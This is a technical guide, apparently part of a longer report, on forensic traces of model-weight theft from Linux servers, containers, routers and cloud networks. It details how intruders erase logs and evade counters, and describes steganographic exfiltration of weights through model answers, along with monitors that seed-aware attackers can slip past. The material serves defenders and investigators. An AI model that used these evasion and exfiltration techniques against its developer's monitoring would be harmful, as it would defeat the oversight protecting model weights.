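Process accounting is the closest Linux equivalent of the Windows records of program execution. When a program exits, the kernel writes a short entry with the first 15 characters of its name, the account, the start time and the running time, which Prefetch does not record. If rclone sent the one terabyte in the example at 100 Mbit/s, its entry would show a running time of about 80,000 seconds. The entry does not include the command's arguments or a usable count of bytes.

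The audit system can record the arguments too. Red Hat's distribution turns it on by default, while Debian and Ubuntu do not install it. It normally records logins and changes of privilege, but it records every command only if an administrator adds a rule for that. With that rule, an entry for rclone would include the source folder and the destination as the intruder typed them, and the account that originally logged in, even if the intruder had since switched to root. A separate rule can record each time a program opens one of the weight files.

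Recording every command fills the log quickly. A typical configuration keeps five files of 8 MB. If each command takes about 1 KB and the server starts 10,000 programs an hour, the log covers only four hours. The entry for a copy that began at 03:03 would be gone by about 07:00, 18 hours before the copying finished.

Forwarding entries to another server solves this, and it works better for audit entries than for process accounting. The audit system writes its entry when rclone starts, so a copy can reach the other server within seconds. Process accounting doesn't write its entry until rclone exits, so the intruder has 22 hours to find the feature and turn it off.

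### Records outside the log folder

A user's command history is in their home folder, so deleting /var/log does not affect it. Magnet Forensics' *Investigating data exfiltration* lists scp, rsync, curl and wget as the commands to look for. In its example case, nobody had cleaned the file server, and its shell history contains the scp command that an employee used to copy documents to a workstation. Bash, the most common Linux shell, saves its history only when the session closes, and an intruder can prevent this by changing one setting or by killing the shell. The history shows that somebody entered a command but not whether it worked, and Bash doesn't record the time of each command unless somebody has configured it to.

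Magnet also suggests searching the general system log for outbound connections. This will find little on most servers, because Linux logs ordinary outbound connections only if an administrator has added a firewall rule to log them.

Package managers, which install and update software, keep a text log in /var/log and a separate database elsewhere. The database usually survives log clearing because the package manager needs it to work. If the intruder installed rclone from the distribution's repositories, the database should list it and, on Red Hat systems, show when it was installed. The database would not list a copy that the intruder downloaded directly.

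An intruder who steals data slowly, such as 33 GB a day for 30 days, might schedule the transfers with a systemd timer or a cron job (an older kind of scheduled task). The task's definition stays on disk until somebody deletes it, and it usually contains the full command.

### What a file's access time shows

Linux file systems store the times when a program last read a file, when its contents last changed and when its properties last changed. Copying a file requires reading it, so the first of these, the access time, can help reveal a copy, but by default Linux does not update it on every read. Doing so would slow the machine down, so since 2009 the default has been a setting called relatime. With relatime, the kernel updates the access time only if the old one is more than 24 hours old or is no later than the last change to the file's contents or properties.

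If a server loaded its model on Monday at 09:00, a theft early on Tuesday would not change the model files' access times, because they would be less than a day old. A theft early on Saturday would update them. Reloading the model later that Saturday would not replace the new times, for the same reason, but reloading it the following Monday would.

When access times survive, their spacing can show how fast something read the files. If the one-terabyte example consists of 100 files of 10 GB each, a program that sends them one at a time at 100 Mbit/s opens a new file about every 13 minutes, whereas loading the model normally reads all 100 within minutes. At 10 Gbit/s the files would be 8 seconds apart, which looks much like ordinary loading. A slow backup could produce the same 13-minute spacing as a theft, so the investigator should check the backup schedule.

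Administrators often turn off file access times on fast storage, and model weights in cloud storage don't have them. An intruder can also set a file's access time to any value with the standard touch command. However, this updates the record of when the file's properties last changed to the current time, and touch cannot set that record to another value. If 100 weight files had their properties changed in the same minute and no maintenance explains it, somebody may have been hiding an earlier read.

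### The bytes a service sent

systemd can count network traffic for each service that it runs, which is the nearest thing Linux has to SRUM's byte counts. *IP Accounting and Access Lists with systemd* (2017), a post about the release that introduced the feature, demonstrates it with a service that repeatedly pings one of Google's servers. When the service stops, systemd writes a line to the journal with the totals, which in the demonstration are 605 packets and 50,880 bytes sent. That is about 84 bytes per packet, although each ping carries only 56 bytes of data, so the count includes packet headers.

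systemd's traffic accounting is off by default, according to Arch Linux's *systemd-system.conf(5)* manual page for the systemd 259 series. An administrator can turn it on for one service or for all of them. If it is off, the counters read "[no data]", according to the Linux security website Linux Audit. Turning it on after a theft doesn't help, because systemd counts only the traffic that follows.

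While the service is running, systemd holds the totals separately from the journal, so clearing the journal should leave the count intact. When the service later stops, systemd should write the full total, including the stolen terabyte, to the new journal. An investigator should therefore search even a cleared journal for this kind of message, which has a fixed identifier. The count is lost if the intruder restarts the service before clearing the journal, because the restart resets the counters and the clearing removes the line that held the old total.

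The total also needs to be compared with totals from similar servers, because it includes the service's normal traffic as well as the stolen data. If an inference server (one that runs a model to answer users) sends 30 GB of answers a day, its counter would reach 300 GB in ten days, or 1.3 TB with a stolen copy of 1 TB. Other servers doing the same work would be near 300 GB. The counters don't record addresses, so a large total could also come from traffic to another machine in the same building.

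The count can miss some traffic. If the intruder broke in through the inference service and started rclone from it, the traffic would count towards that service. But if the intruder logged in over SSH, rclone would belong to the login session, and accounting for the inference service alone would miss it. According to the manual page *systemd.resource-control(5)*, the feature works only for system services, not for services that an ordinary user runs. It also counts some connections under the systemd component that opened them for a service, rather than under the service itself. It does not count traffic from programs that build their own network packets through a raw socket.

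### Deleted files

How an intruder empties a log affects what the file system keeps. Many intruders cut the file to zero length, which preserves its creation time on ext4 and XFS, the two most common Linux file systems for servers. If a log was created on 1 September but its first entry is from 13 September, a person or program emptied it. Some log-rotation settings also empty logs this way, so the investigator should check them first.

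If the intruder deletes the file instead, useful information may remain in its inode, the file system's record of the file's size, times and position on the disk. When a file is deleted, ext4 clears the size and position but adds the time of deletion. XFS often leaves the position in place for a file stored in a few large pieces, so recovery tools can sometimes find its contents directly. The name is harder to recover because ext4 has wiped the names of deleted files since Linux 5.13, released in 2021.

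Each of the two file systems also has its own journal, separate from systemd's, which it uses to repair itself after a crash. This journal contains recent changes to inodes and folders, and can include an older copy of a deleted file's inode that gives the file's location on the disk. By default, it does not contain file contents. It is often between 128 MB and 1 GB, and the file system continually reuses the space, so a busy server may overwrite the relevant part within hours.

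These traces could matter if the thief compressed the weights before sending them. New data may take weeks to overwrite all of a deleted 144 GB file. Many distributions send the TRIM command to solid-state drives once a week instead of at each deletion, so an investigator who arrives within a few days has a better chance of recovering data than on a typical Windows laptop. An intruder could avoid leaving these traces by sending each piece as soon as it was ready, or by working in /dev/shm, a folder that exists only in memory.

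When a file is deleted, Linux removes its name but keeps its contents until the last program using it closes it. If the intruder deleted a text log and didn't restart the logging service, the investigator can copy the complete log through the /proc folder, where Linux shows information about running processes. The same method can recover rclone if the intruder deleted it but it is still running. The recovered file is complete, so the investigator can compare its hash with that of the program in the official release without the partial-hash problem of Amcache.

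### Memory and live connections

Restarting the server destroys those open files, along with everything else in memory. According to Aqua Security's *Selective memory dump for deep container forensic analysis*, a memory capture can contain the tree of running processes, open network connections and any kernel modules an intruder has added. It can also contain shell commands not yet written to the history file, and the password or key for a cloud account.

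A transfer is much easier to investigate while it is still running. The standard Linux tool ss can list each open connection with the program's name, the destination address and the bytes sent so far. The kernel discards the byte count when the connection closes. Because rclone may open a new connection for each file, the byte counts shown at any moment can be far below the total sent.

Capturing all of a large server's memory is slow. Sending 2 TB over a 10 Gbit/s link would take about 27 minutes, and the memory would keep changing in the meantime. Saving the list of network connections and the details of suspicious processes takes seconds, so investigators can do that first.

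### Containers

Many inference servers run the model in a container, a group of processes that has its own view of the file system but shares the machine's kernel. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, starts and stops them in groups called pods. It routinely replaces pods, for example to install a new version, and this may destroy evidence even if an intruder deletes nothing.

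containerd, a program that runs containers for Kubernetes, starts each container from a read-only image. Its documentation, *Content Flow*, explains that containerd uses this image to prepare a file system on the node's disk. Changes go into a writable layer. If an intruder downloads rclone into the container, that layer holds the program, its settings and the shell history. An investigator with access to the node can read them while the container still exists. When Kubernetes deletes the pod, containerd removes the layer, and the files become ordinary deleted data on the node.

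The node keeps a separate record of its containers in the log of the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that runs on each node. This log records when pods and containers started and ended, and with what exit code. *Container forensics* (2026) recommends it as "arguably the most durable artifact". That is fair if the intruder controls only the container, which normally gives no access to the node's logs. But the kubelet usually writes to the node's systemd journal, so an intruder with root access to the node can clear its log too. containerd's state files may briefly outlast a container, but they are stored in memory under /run and disappear when the node restarts.

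Kubernetes also stores short messages about pods on the machines that manage the whole system rather than on the node, but it deletes these messages after an hour by default. It can keep a longer audit log of requests to start or change pods if an administrator has configured one. In *Investigating Security Incidents with Forensic Snapshots in Kubernetes*, Goldoni and Stoyanov describe intruders who disguise their own containers as legitimate work or schedule them to run repeatedly. The audit log would be useful against such intruders because a pod that mounts the weights but isn't in any deployment plan would stand out there, even if the pod no longer existed.

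How much survives may also depend on how a container ends. Alharbi (2026), in *A Forensic Study of Artifact Persistence in Containerd-Based Kubernetes Workloads*, a SANS research paper, designed laboratory tests of what investigators can recover from memory and disk afterwards:

1. Alharbi grouped seven ways of terminating a container into five categories.
2. The simulated attacks followed the methods of TeamTNT, a group known for breaking into cloud systems.
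3. A purpose-built script, k8fc.sh, collected files and records from the system.
4. Each test included two memory images and a search of the disk for text left by the attack.

The disk search is a sensible test because fragments of a deleted layer can remain even when containerd no longer lists the container. However, attacks like TeamTNT's usually aim to steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency, and involve far less than a terabyte of data. A developer could repeat the tests on a spare node with rclone and a large file to learn what their own settings leave behind.

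If the container is still running, an investigator can use Kubernetes to save a checkpoint, a copy of the container's memory and changed files, before it disappears. Reber (2023), in *Forensic container analysis*, demonstrates the method with a small container that creates files and holds information in memory, both of which an investigator can look for in the checkpoint. According to Luntry's *Форензика для контейнеров и контейнерных инфраструктур* (2025), a set of Russian slides on container forensics, Kubernetes has enabled the feature by default since version 1.30. It requires the CRIU program and a suitable container runtime, such as containerd 2.0 or later. A container that uses GPUs may need further software, so a developer should test this on an inference server before an emergency.

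### A terabyte copied straight from the server

In the one-terabyte example, suppose an intruder logs in to an inference server over SSH and obtains root access. The weights are in 100 files on the server's own disk, and the server last read them on Monday. From 03:03 on Saturday until 01:16 on Sunday, the intruder uses rclone to copy the weights out at 100 Mbit/s, then deletes rclone, empties /var/log and erases the shell history. The investigator arrives on Sunday afternoon, before anybody has restarted the server.

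| Question | Default settings | Extra records, copied to another machine in time |
|---|---|---|
| Was a copying tool present? | Perhaps, from deleted data on the disk | Yes, from an audited command |
| Did it run? | Probably no direct record | Yes, from an audited command or process accounting |
| How many bytes left? | No record for each program | About 1 TB, if systemd counted traffic for login sessions |
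| Where did they go? | No record | Perhaps, from the destination in the command |
| What did they contain? | Access times suggest the weights | An audit rule shows that rclone opened the weight files |

With default settings, the best evidence is the access times. They would run from 03:03 on Saturday to 01:03 on Sunday, when rclone opened the last file, with a new file opened every 13 minutes. Together with an empty log folder, they would justify treating the case as a suspected theft, but they would not prove that any data left the site. If the inference service reloaded the model on Monday before anyone saved the access times, this evidence would be lost too.

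The entries in the right-hand column depend on decisions made before the break-in and on the intruder not interfering. The audited command is the most dependable entry because its record leaves the server at 03:03. Process accounting and systemd's byte count would not be written until Sunday, and an intruder who knew about them could disable both on Saturday. Without them, an investigator has to get the amount of data from whole-machine measurements, such as those collected by the monitoring package sysstat, or from network devices and cloud flow logs.

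## What do network devices record about data leaving?

With its default settings, the cleaned Linux server in the example had no record of how much data rclone sent or where it went. A router or firewall that the data passed through may have recorded both in a flow record, which summarises one exchange of traffic between two machines. An intruder with root access to the server can't use it to edit that record, because that device sends the record to a separate machine.

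### How a router builds a flow record

NetFlow, which Cisco developed, and IPFIX, the open standard that grew out of it, work in much the same way. For each packet, the router does the following:

1. It reads the source and destination addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol. Packets that match on all five belong to the same flow.
2. It looks for that flow in a table in its memory, called the flow cache, and creates an entry if there is none.
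3. It adds one to the entry's packet count, adds the packet's length to the byte count and updates the time of the last packet.
4. When the flow ends or a timer runs out, it sends the entry to a collector, a separate server that stores the records.

According to Cisco's *Configuring NetFlow*, a device exports a flow record when the two machines close their connection or when a timeout occurs. By default, Cisco's Flexible NetFlow exports a flow after 15 seconds without traffic or after 30 minutes of activity, so a long transfer reaches the collector as several records. Extreme Networks' *Flow Expiration Criteria* notes that the collector's software has to join these together.

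If rclone sent the one-terabyte example at 100 Mbit/s over a single connection, a router with Cisco's defaults would export 45 records. The first might look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source | 10.20.4.17, port 50514 |
| Destination | 203.0.113.80, port 443 |
| Protocol | TCP |
| First and last packet | 03:03:00 and 03:33:00 |
| Packets | 15,000,000 |
| Bytes | 22,500,000,000 |

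The record doesn't include the content of the traffic, and port 443 gives little clue to the content or the program because it is the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

Flow sizes can sometimes suggest what was sent. If rclone opened a new connection for each of the 100 weight files, the collector would receive 100 records of a little over 10 GB each, since the byte counts include packet headers. Real weight files often differ slightly in size. If the flows differed in the same way and in the same order, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence. The sizes would not match if rclone split the files into parts or sent several over one connection.

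Flow totals are easy to get wrong. If three routers on the path each export a record of the same 1 TB transfer, adding the records together gives 3 TB. Most gateways replace internal addresses with a shared public one, so a record made on the gateway's outer side won't identify the server. Export packets usually travel by UDP, a protocol that doesn't resend lost data, so some records may never reach the collector. The collector can detect the gap from sequence numbers in the packet headers.

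No standard sets how long a collector keeps its records, but storage space rarely prevents keeping them for a long time. At about 50 bytes each, 100 million records a day take up 5 GB, so a full year would fit on a 2 TB disk.

### What sampling does to the numbers

Busy routers often examine only a fraction of packets to save processing power. If a transfer has *n* packets and the router picks each with probability *p*, it samples about *np* of them, and the collector divides the sampled count by *p* to estimate the total. For small *p*, the relative standard error of that estimate is

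1 / √(*np*).

At 1,500 bytes per packet, the one-terabyte example is about 667 million packets. A router that samples 1 in 1,000 would pick about 667,000 of them, which gives a relative standard error of 0.12%. The estimated volume would normally be within 2.4 GB of the actual amount, so sampling barely affects the evidence.

If the thief compresses the copy to 62.5 GB and sends equal parts to 10,000 destinations, the transfer takes about 41.7 million packets in total.

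| | Whole transfer | One destination |
|---|---|---|
| True size | 62.5 GB | 6.25 MB |
| Expected samples | 41,700 | 4.2 |
| Relative standard error | 0.5% | 49% |

The estimated total is still accurate to about 1%, but the estimates for single destinations are not. Most destinations would have between one and eight samples, so their estimates would range from 1.5 MB to 12 MB, and about 155 of the 10,000 would have no samples. The accurate total helps only if the investigator can tell the thief's destinations from everyone else's. In a company that sends its users 3 TB a day, 62.5 GB is 2% of one day's traffic.

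Sampling is more likely to miss an intruder's commands than a large data transfer. A short login session of 500 packets has a 61% chance of leaving no sample. If an investigator finds a terabyte leaving a server but no sign of anyone connecting to that server, sampling may have missed the connection.

An investigator should also check that the collector scaled up the sampled byte counts by the correct factor. If one packet in 1,000 is sampled and the collector isn't configured to account for the sampling, it will show a 1 TB transfer as 1 GB.

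### What firewalls, proxies and egress gateways add

Other devices on the outbound path handle the same packets for different purposes, and their logs can fill some of the gaps in a flow record.

| Device | What its log can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Whether a rule allowed the connection, and which internal address was behind a shared public one | Many log a connection only when it closes |
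| Proxy, which makes web requests on behalf of other machines | The site's name, often the user's account, and the full web address if the proxy decrypts traffic | Covers only programs that use it |
| Egress gateway | Attempts to reach destinations that are not on the approved list | Covers only traffic that passes through it |

A firewall that logs connections when they close would have no entry for the 22-hour transfer until 01:16 on Sunday. Blocked connections can provide evidence earlier, because an intruder who doesn't know which destinations are approved may try several before finding one that works. The gateway would then have a record of refused connections from a server that doesn't normally connect to new destinations.

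A proxy can make flow records less informative. The proxy makes the outbound connection itself, so a router beyond it records the proxy's address as the source instead of the original server's. The investigator then needs the proxy's own log to trace a terabyte leaving the proxy to the server that sent it.

### Cloud flow logs

If the server is in a public cloud, the provider can produce flow records. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls them VPC flow logs. A VPC, or virtual private cloud, is a customer's own network inside AWS. AWS collects the logs outside the customer's virtual machines, so an intruder with root access to a server cannot change them from that server.

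AWS's *Flow log records* lists the same basic fields as NetFlow. Each record covers up to 10 minutes by default, or a minute or less on AWS's newer, Nitro-based machines. The 22-hour transfer over one connection would appear as about 134 records of 7.5 GB, or at least 1,334 records of up to 750 MB. The recorded times can be up to 60 seconds late. Records usually reach storage within 5 to 10 minutes, but AWS does not guarantee this, so an investigator who looks during a theft may see an incomplete total.

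The default format omits fields that an investigator would want. A customer can choose a custom format that adds the virtual machine's identifier, the direction of the traffic, the packet's original addresses and, for containers in AWS's own container service, the container's identifier. The original addresses matter when servers reach the internet through a NAT gateway, which lets many machines share a public address. With the default fields, one record at the gateway shows the server sending data to the gateway and another shows the gateway sending data to an outside address, but neither contains anything that links them.

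None of the three largest providers records flows until a customer asks for it:

| Provider | On by default? | Period covered by each record | How long the records last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | No | Up to 10 minutes, or 1 minute on Nitro | Indefinitely in AWS's log service, unless the customer sets a limit |
| Google Cloud | No | 5 seconds by default, from a sample of packets | 30 days in the default log store |
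| Microsoft Azure | No | 1 minute | Until the customer's retention setting deletes them |

The AWS retention rule comes from Tenable's *3.7 Ensure VPC flow logging is enabled in all VPCs*, which reproduces an item from a security checklist. The checklist's sample command makes AWS record only rejected traffic, which helps to spot an intruder probing the network. But stolen data leaves as accepted traffic, so a customer who copied the command unchanged would have flow logs with no record of the theft.

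AWS's *vpc-flow-logs-enabled* describes an automatic check that reports any VPC without flow logs. Specifying the type of traffic is optional, so a VPC that logs only some of its traffic might still pass. An investigator should therefore check which traffic the logs record before treating an empty search as evidence against a theft.

### How a baseline turns volume into suspicion

Monitoring software calculates a baseline, the usual amount of data leaving each machine, and measures how far a new amount departs from it. The baseline is specific to each machine because a terabyte leaving a backup server may be normal, while 5 GB leaving a payroll machine may not be.

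The inference server described earlier sends users an average of 30 GB a day. Suppose the daily amount has a standard deviation of 3 GB. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would go off on any day above 39 GB. The next table shows what happens when a thief spreads the transfer of a stolen copy evenly over 30 days. The last column compares the whole month's total with the baseline. If the days vary independently, the standard deviation of a 30-day total is 3 × √30, or about 16.4 GB.

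| Size of the copy | Extra data per day | Departure on one day | Departure over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 33 GB | 11 standard deviations | 61 |
| 144 GB | 4.8 GB | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 62.5 GB | 2.1 GB | 0.7 | 3.8 |

If the daily amounts follow a normal distribution, the daily alarm has about an 8% chance of going off on each day of the 144 GB theft and a 1% chance on each day of the 62.5 GB theft. Over the month, the chance of at least one alarm is about 92% for the larger theft and 27% for the smaller. A monthly total would probably reveal both, and it is harder to dismiss than one or two isolated alarms. In practice the monthly figures would be less clear, because traffic on one day is not independent of traffic on the next. For example, a popular new feature can raise traffic for weeks. If the software updates its baseline every night, the theft may also gradually raise the baseline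 until it no longer looks unusual. An investigator can later avoid this by calculating the baseline from a period before the break-in, if the records go back that far.

A breakdown by destination can expose a copy that the total hides. The thief's best way to avoid this is to use a destination that the company already trusts. Suppose the developer keeps backups in S3, AWS's storage service, and has approved S3 on its gateway. If the thief opens an S3 account too, the stolen data will go to the same address ranges as the backups. AWS's custom format can label a destination as S3, but the label doesn't identify the customer who owns the storage. A proxy log might identify the customer, because the web address often includes the name of the storage area.

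Traffic that avoids the gateway leaves no record there. This includes traffic over a phone hotspot and copies between two accounts at one provider, both described earlier. Large organisations often also have direct links to partners and separate networks for managing equipment, which can bypass the gateway too. A developer can look for these routes by comparing the gateway's totals with flow records collected close to the servers. If the servers sent 5 TB towards the outside and the gateway passed 4 TB, the remaining terabyte took another route.

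### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

Limiting how fast data can leave a network gives defenders more time to use these records. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025 and describes them as one of more than 100 security measures, and the one most specific to protecting model weights. Its security systems can also block traffic that looks like theft. Anthropic intends the limits to work eventually even against an attacker who has otherwise "significantly compromised" its systems. It also reports that setting the limits required its staff to find out what data was leaving and why, which improved their ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

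Anthropic has not published the limits, and the announcement reports no tests of them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) warns that the first version of the full set of protections would "almost certainly not be perfect". It also says Anthropic may turn measures off for a model that turns out not to need them, so an investigator would have to ask which limits were in force on the day in question.

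To make a theft last at least 30 days, a developer has to hold unexplained outgoing traffic below 3.1 Mbit/s for the one-terabyte copy, or below 0.19 Mbit/s for a copy of 62.5 GB. The second limit is less than several people would need for internet voice calls with good sound quality, and staff could hardly work within it. Strict limits are therefore practical only on machines that have little reason to send anything out.

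An inference server cannot be one of those machines, because sending data out is its purpose.

### Weights hidden in a model's answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) examines how a thief who controls an inference server could take advantage of this. The thief slightly alters the model's choice of words so that each answer reads normally but encodes a few bits of the weights. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and decodes them. This is steganography, the hiding of a message inside an innocent one. In flow records, the theft would look like ordinary answers going to users.

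Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts of model weights by speed. A fast theft ends before anybody can intervene, for example because 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives a response team a chance to stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth stealing. They aim to force a thief who wants to stay hidden into the slow category.

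The method works because a model's answers are less random than they seem. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the server uses a random number to choose among them. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which a computer can reproduce the whole sequence. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second server should choose the same tokens. It doesn't always, because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens could change this way.

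The check works as follows:

1. A logging system outside the inference server's control saves each prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model. It reads the whole answer in one pass, which is several times cheaper than generating it.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely rounding differences were to produce that choice with that seed.
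4. It labels a plausible token safe. An implausible one is suspicious if it was among the model's top few choices before the random numbers came in, and dangerous if it was not.

The labels limit how much data a thief can hide in an answer. A token conveys nothing where it is the only plausible one, and a choice between two plausible tokens can convey one bit. A suspicious token from the top eight can convey at most three bits, while a free choice from the whole vocabulary could convey about 16.

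Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on 500 real user prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens, using two Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen models, the larger of which was Qwen3-30B-A3B. On that model, the check reduced the hidden capacity to less than 0.5%, with a false-positive rate of 0.01% of tokens. (The abstract omits the percent sign, which would make the rate a hundred times higher.) For a 1 TB model on a service that sends 1,000 GB of text a day, the minimum time to steal the model rises from about one day to more than 200.

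The 200 days assume an uncompressed copy. Half a percent of 1,000 GB is 5 GB a day, enough to send 144 GB in 29 days or 62.5 GB in less than two weeks, so the same check may still allow an intermediate theft rather than a slow one if the thief compresses the weights. However, 0.5% is an upper bound for a thief who knows the seeds and can predict exactly what the verifier will accept. Rinberg and colleagues expect real thieves to manage much less.

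False positives also add up over the length of an answer. If 0.01% of honest tokens raise a flag independently, about 5% of honest 500-token answers contain at least one. A large service can't investigate one answer in twenty, so it needs a rule for combining flags, which Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave to the developer.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) first tests the simplest rule, an alarm at the first dangerous token. Over runs of 250 answers, this rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest runs on all four models. It also missed every theft by an attacker who did not know the seed, because that attacker's altered tokens stayed among the model's top choices and so counted as suspicious rather than dangerous.

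Their own monitor looks at whole answers and combines the evidence. It first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily, and sets a cautious upper bound *q* on that rate. It then keeps a score that starts at 1, and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The weight λ depends only on earlier answers. If *q* is 10% and λ is 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean answer halves it. Honest answers therefore tend to keep the score low, while a steady excess of mismatches drives it up. The monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and raises an alarm at 200. If honest traffic keeps behaving as it did during calibration, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

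In the tests, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed did better because they could limit their changes to the near-ties where honest mismatches also occur. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor never caught them within 250 answers, even when they hid 0.03 bits in each token. If a token is about four bytes of text, the service that sends 1,000 GB a day would leak just under 1 GB a day at that rate. The uncompressed terabyte would take nearly three years to leak, but a 144 GB copy would take about five months.

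The saved prompts, answers and seeds give investigators an off-host record they can use after the event. Anyone with a trusted copy of the model can rerun the saved prompts and check the answers for tampering, even if the inference server's logs are empty. This works only if the developer recorded the seeds and hasn't deleted the conversations for privacy reasons. It also assumes that the thief couldn't alter the log, influence the seeds or predict which answers the verifier would pick, and that no data got out by another route, such as the timing of the replies.

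### When the intruder controls the router

Intruders can also attack the devices that all these records depend on. Salt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to China, broke into the routers of several large telecommunications companies. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, reported in February 2025 that the intruders had mostly logged in with stolen passwords. They used a tool called JumbledPath to capture traffic on a remote Cisco router through a chain of other machines, and to try to clear logs and disable logging along that chain.

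Talos's account covers ordinary device logs, not flow records, but an intruder with administrator access to a router also controls its flow exports. The intruder could stop them, send them to the wrong address or exclude one server's traffic. Changing the sampling rate would be harder to notice. If the router began sampling 1 packet in 100,000 while the collector still multiplied by 1,000, the stolen terabyte would appear as 10 GB, and every other total would shrink by the same factor.

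An intruder who controls the router would also need access to the collector to delete records the router has already sent. With a 30-minute timeout, an intruder who gained control ten hours into the 22-hour transfer would be too late to hide about 450 GB of it. Someone on the internal network might add false records without controlling the router, because NetFlow over UDP doesn't verify who sent a packet and a sender can fake the router's address.

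An investigator who doubts the router's records should therefore look for records of the same traffic from a device with a different administrator, such as the cloud provider's flow logs or the internet provider's flow records. If the internet provider recorded 1 TB from the company to one address and the company's router recorded 10 GB, the difference is far too large for lost packets or sampling error to explain.

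## Can performance monitoring show a bulk read of data?

Operations teams measure how busy each disk, network adapter and server is, so that they can trace faults and decide when to buy more equipment. When an intruder copies 1 TB of weights, a disk or storage system has to read 1 TB and a network adapter has to send it, and these measurements record both. An intruder who clears the security logs may leave the measurements alone, because they don't look like security records and are often stored on another machine.

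According to ADMIN Magazine, a publication for system administrators, few IT departments are likely to monitor all their systems comprehensively. AI developers probably monitor theirs more thoroughly than most, because idle accelerators are expensive.

| Source | How often it measures | How long the data lasts by default | Where the data is |
|---|---|---|---|
| sysstat, a Linux monitoring package | Every 10 minutes | Often about a month | On the host |
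| Prometheus, a program that collects measurements from many machines | Every minute | 15 days | Usually on a monitoring server |
| Storage arrays | Varies by maker | Varies by maker | On the array or its management server |
| AWS's S3 storage, if the customer turns on request measurements | Every minute | 15 months, with less detail as it ages | With AWS |
| Network switch ports | Running total, which a monitoring server often reads every 5 minutes | Depends on the monitoring server | On the monitoring server |
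| Solid-state drives | Running total without dates | The life of the drive | Inside the drive |
| System Insights, an optional part of Windows Server | Every hour | 1 year | On the host |
| Storage Spaces Direct, Windows storage shared by several servers | Every 10 seconds, with less detail as it ages | 400 days | On the group of servers |

### The Linux kernel's running totals

The Linux kernel counts the bytes sent by each network adapter and read from each disk. Every ten minutes, sysstat saves these counters to that day's file. A history setting of 28 days keeps about a month of files, according to *sysstat(5)*, the manual page for its settings. A configuration file on the public log server of RDO, a community version of the OpenStack cloud software, uses that value and turns on disk statistics.

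sysstat is not always running. Microsoft's *Best practices monitoring utilization with sysstat* gives Debian and Ubuntu users instructions for turning it on by hand, but Ubuntu has included it since version 24.04. According to Basak, in *sysstat service is not enabled by default*, new installations of that version started it automatically, but machines upgraded from older versions did not. Ubuntu's developers fixed this in the following version.

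In the 22-hour theft from a Linux server, sysstat would have recorded an extra 12.5 MB/s of outgoing traffic in 134 consecutive samples. However, sysstat normally saves its files in /var/log/sa, or /var/log/sysstat on Ubuntu, so an intruder who empties /var/log deletes them too. The sysstat files survive only if somebody copied them elsewhere or the intruder deleted the text logs one by one.

The kernel always counts how much data each network adapter has sent since the server last started, and clearing the logs doesn't reset that count. An investigator who arrives on Sunday afternoon, before anybody has restarted the server, can read a total that would include the stolen terabyte. Systemd's count for a service would include it too, but only if an administrator had turned that count on beforehand.

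sysstat may even preserve that total after the intruder has deleted its files. It saves the kernel's running totals and calculates the differences later, so the next ten-minute record would still include the stolen terabyte, provided that the folder exists.

The disk counter is less reliable because Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory. If the weights are still there from the last time the model started, rclone can read them without using the disk.

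### Measurements held on a monitoring server

A Prometheus server collects current counters from each monitored machine, by default once a minute. An intruder who controls a machine can stop the program that reports its counters or make it report false figures, but that control doesn't let them change data the server has already stored. Prometheus has an administrative interface that can delete data over the network, but the documentation lists it as off by default.

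The main problem is how soon the data expires. Prometheus keeps 15 days of data by default, as does the copy built into Red Hat's OpenShift, according to Red Hat's *OCP, default retention time for in-cluster prometheus is 15d, not 11d*. Virtuozzo's *Configuring retention policy for Prometheus metrics* describes a storage product that keeps its metrics for only seven days, on a separate management machine. If someone stole the terabyte at a steady rate over 30 days and the theft was discovered on the last day, 15 days of measurements would show 500 GB of it and seven days would show 233 GB.

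Keeping the data longer takes very little disk space. Prometheus's storage guide gives an average of one to two bytes per measurement, so a year of readings from one counter, taken every minute, needs about 1 MB at most. Ten thousand such counters would fit in roughly 10 GB.

On Kubernetes, Prometheus can usually also attribute network traffic to a pod, and the measurements remain after Kubernetes deletes that pod. It can't separate out the traffic of a pod that shares the node's network connection, because that traffic is mixed with the node's.

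### Storage systems, switches and drives

Storage arrays usually count the data read from each volume. An intruder who controls only the inference server has no administrator rights on the array, so the array's figures should survive even if the intruder wipes the server's logs. AWS can count the bytes downloaded from each S3 bucket, but only after the customer turns this measurement on.

A switch counts every byte that passes through each of its ports. These counts are a useful check on flow records because an intruder can't distort them by changing a router's sampling rate. Data leaving the server counts as incoming data on the switch port, so the directions are easy to confuse.

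Older 32-bit port counters can also give totals that are far too low. They return to zero after about 4.3 GB, which takes 3.4 seconds at 10 Gbit/s, so a monitoring server that reads one every five minutes would record less than 4.3 GB for an interval in which the port carried 375 GB. The 64-bit counters on current switches would take centuries to return to zero at that speed.

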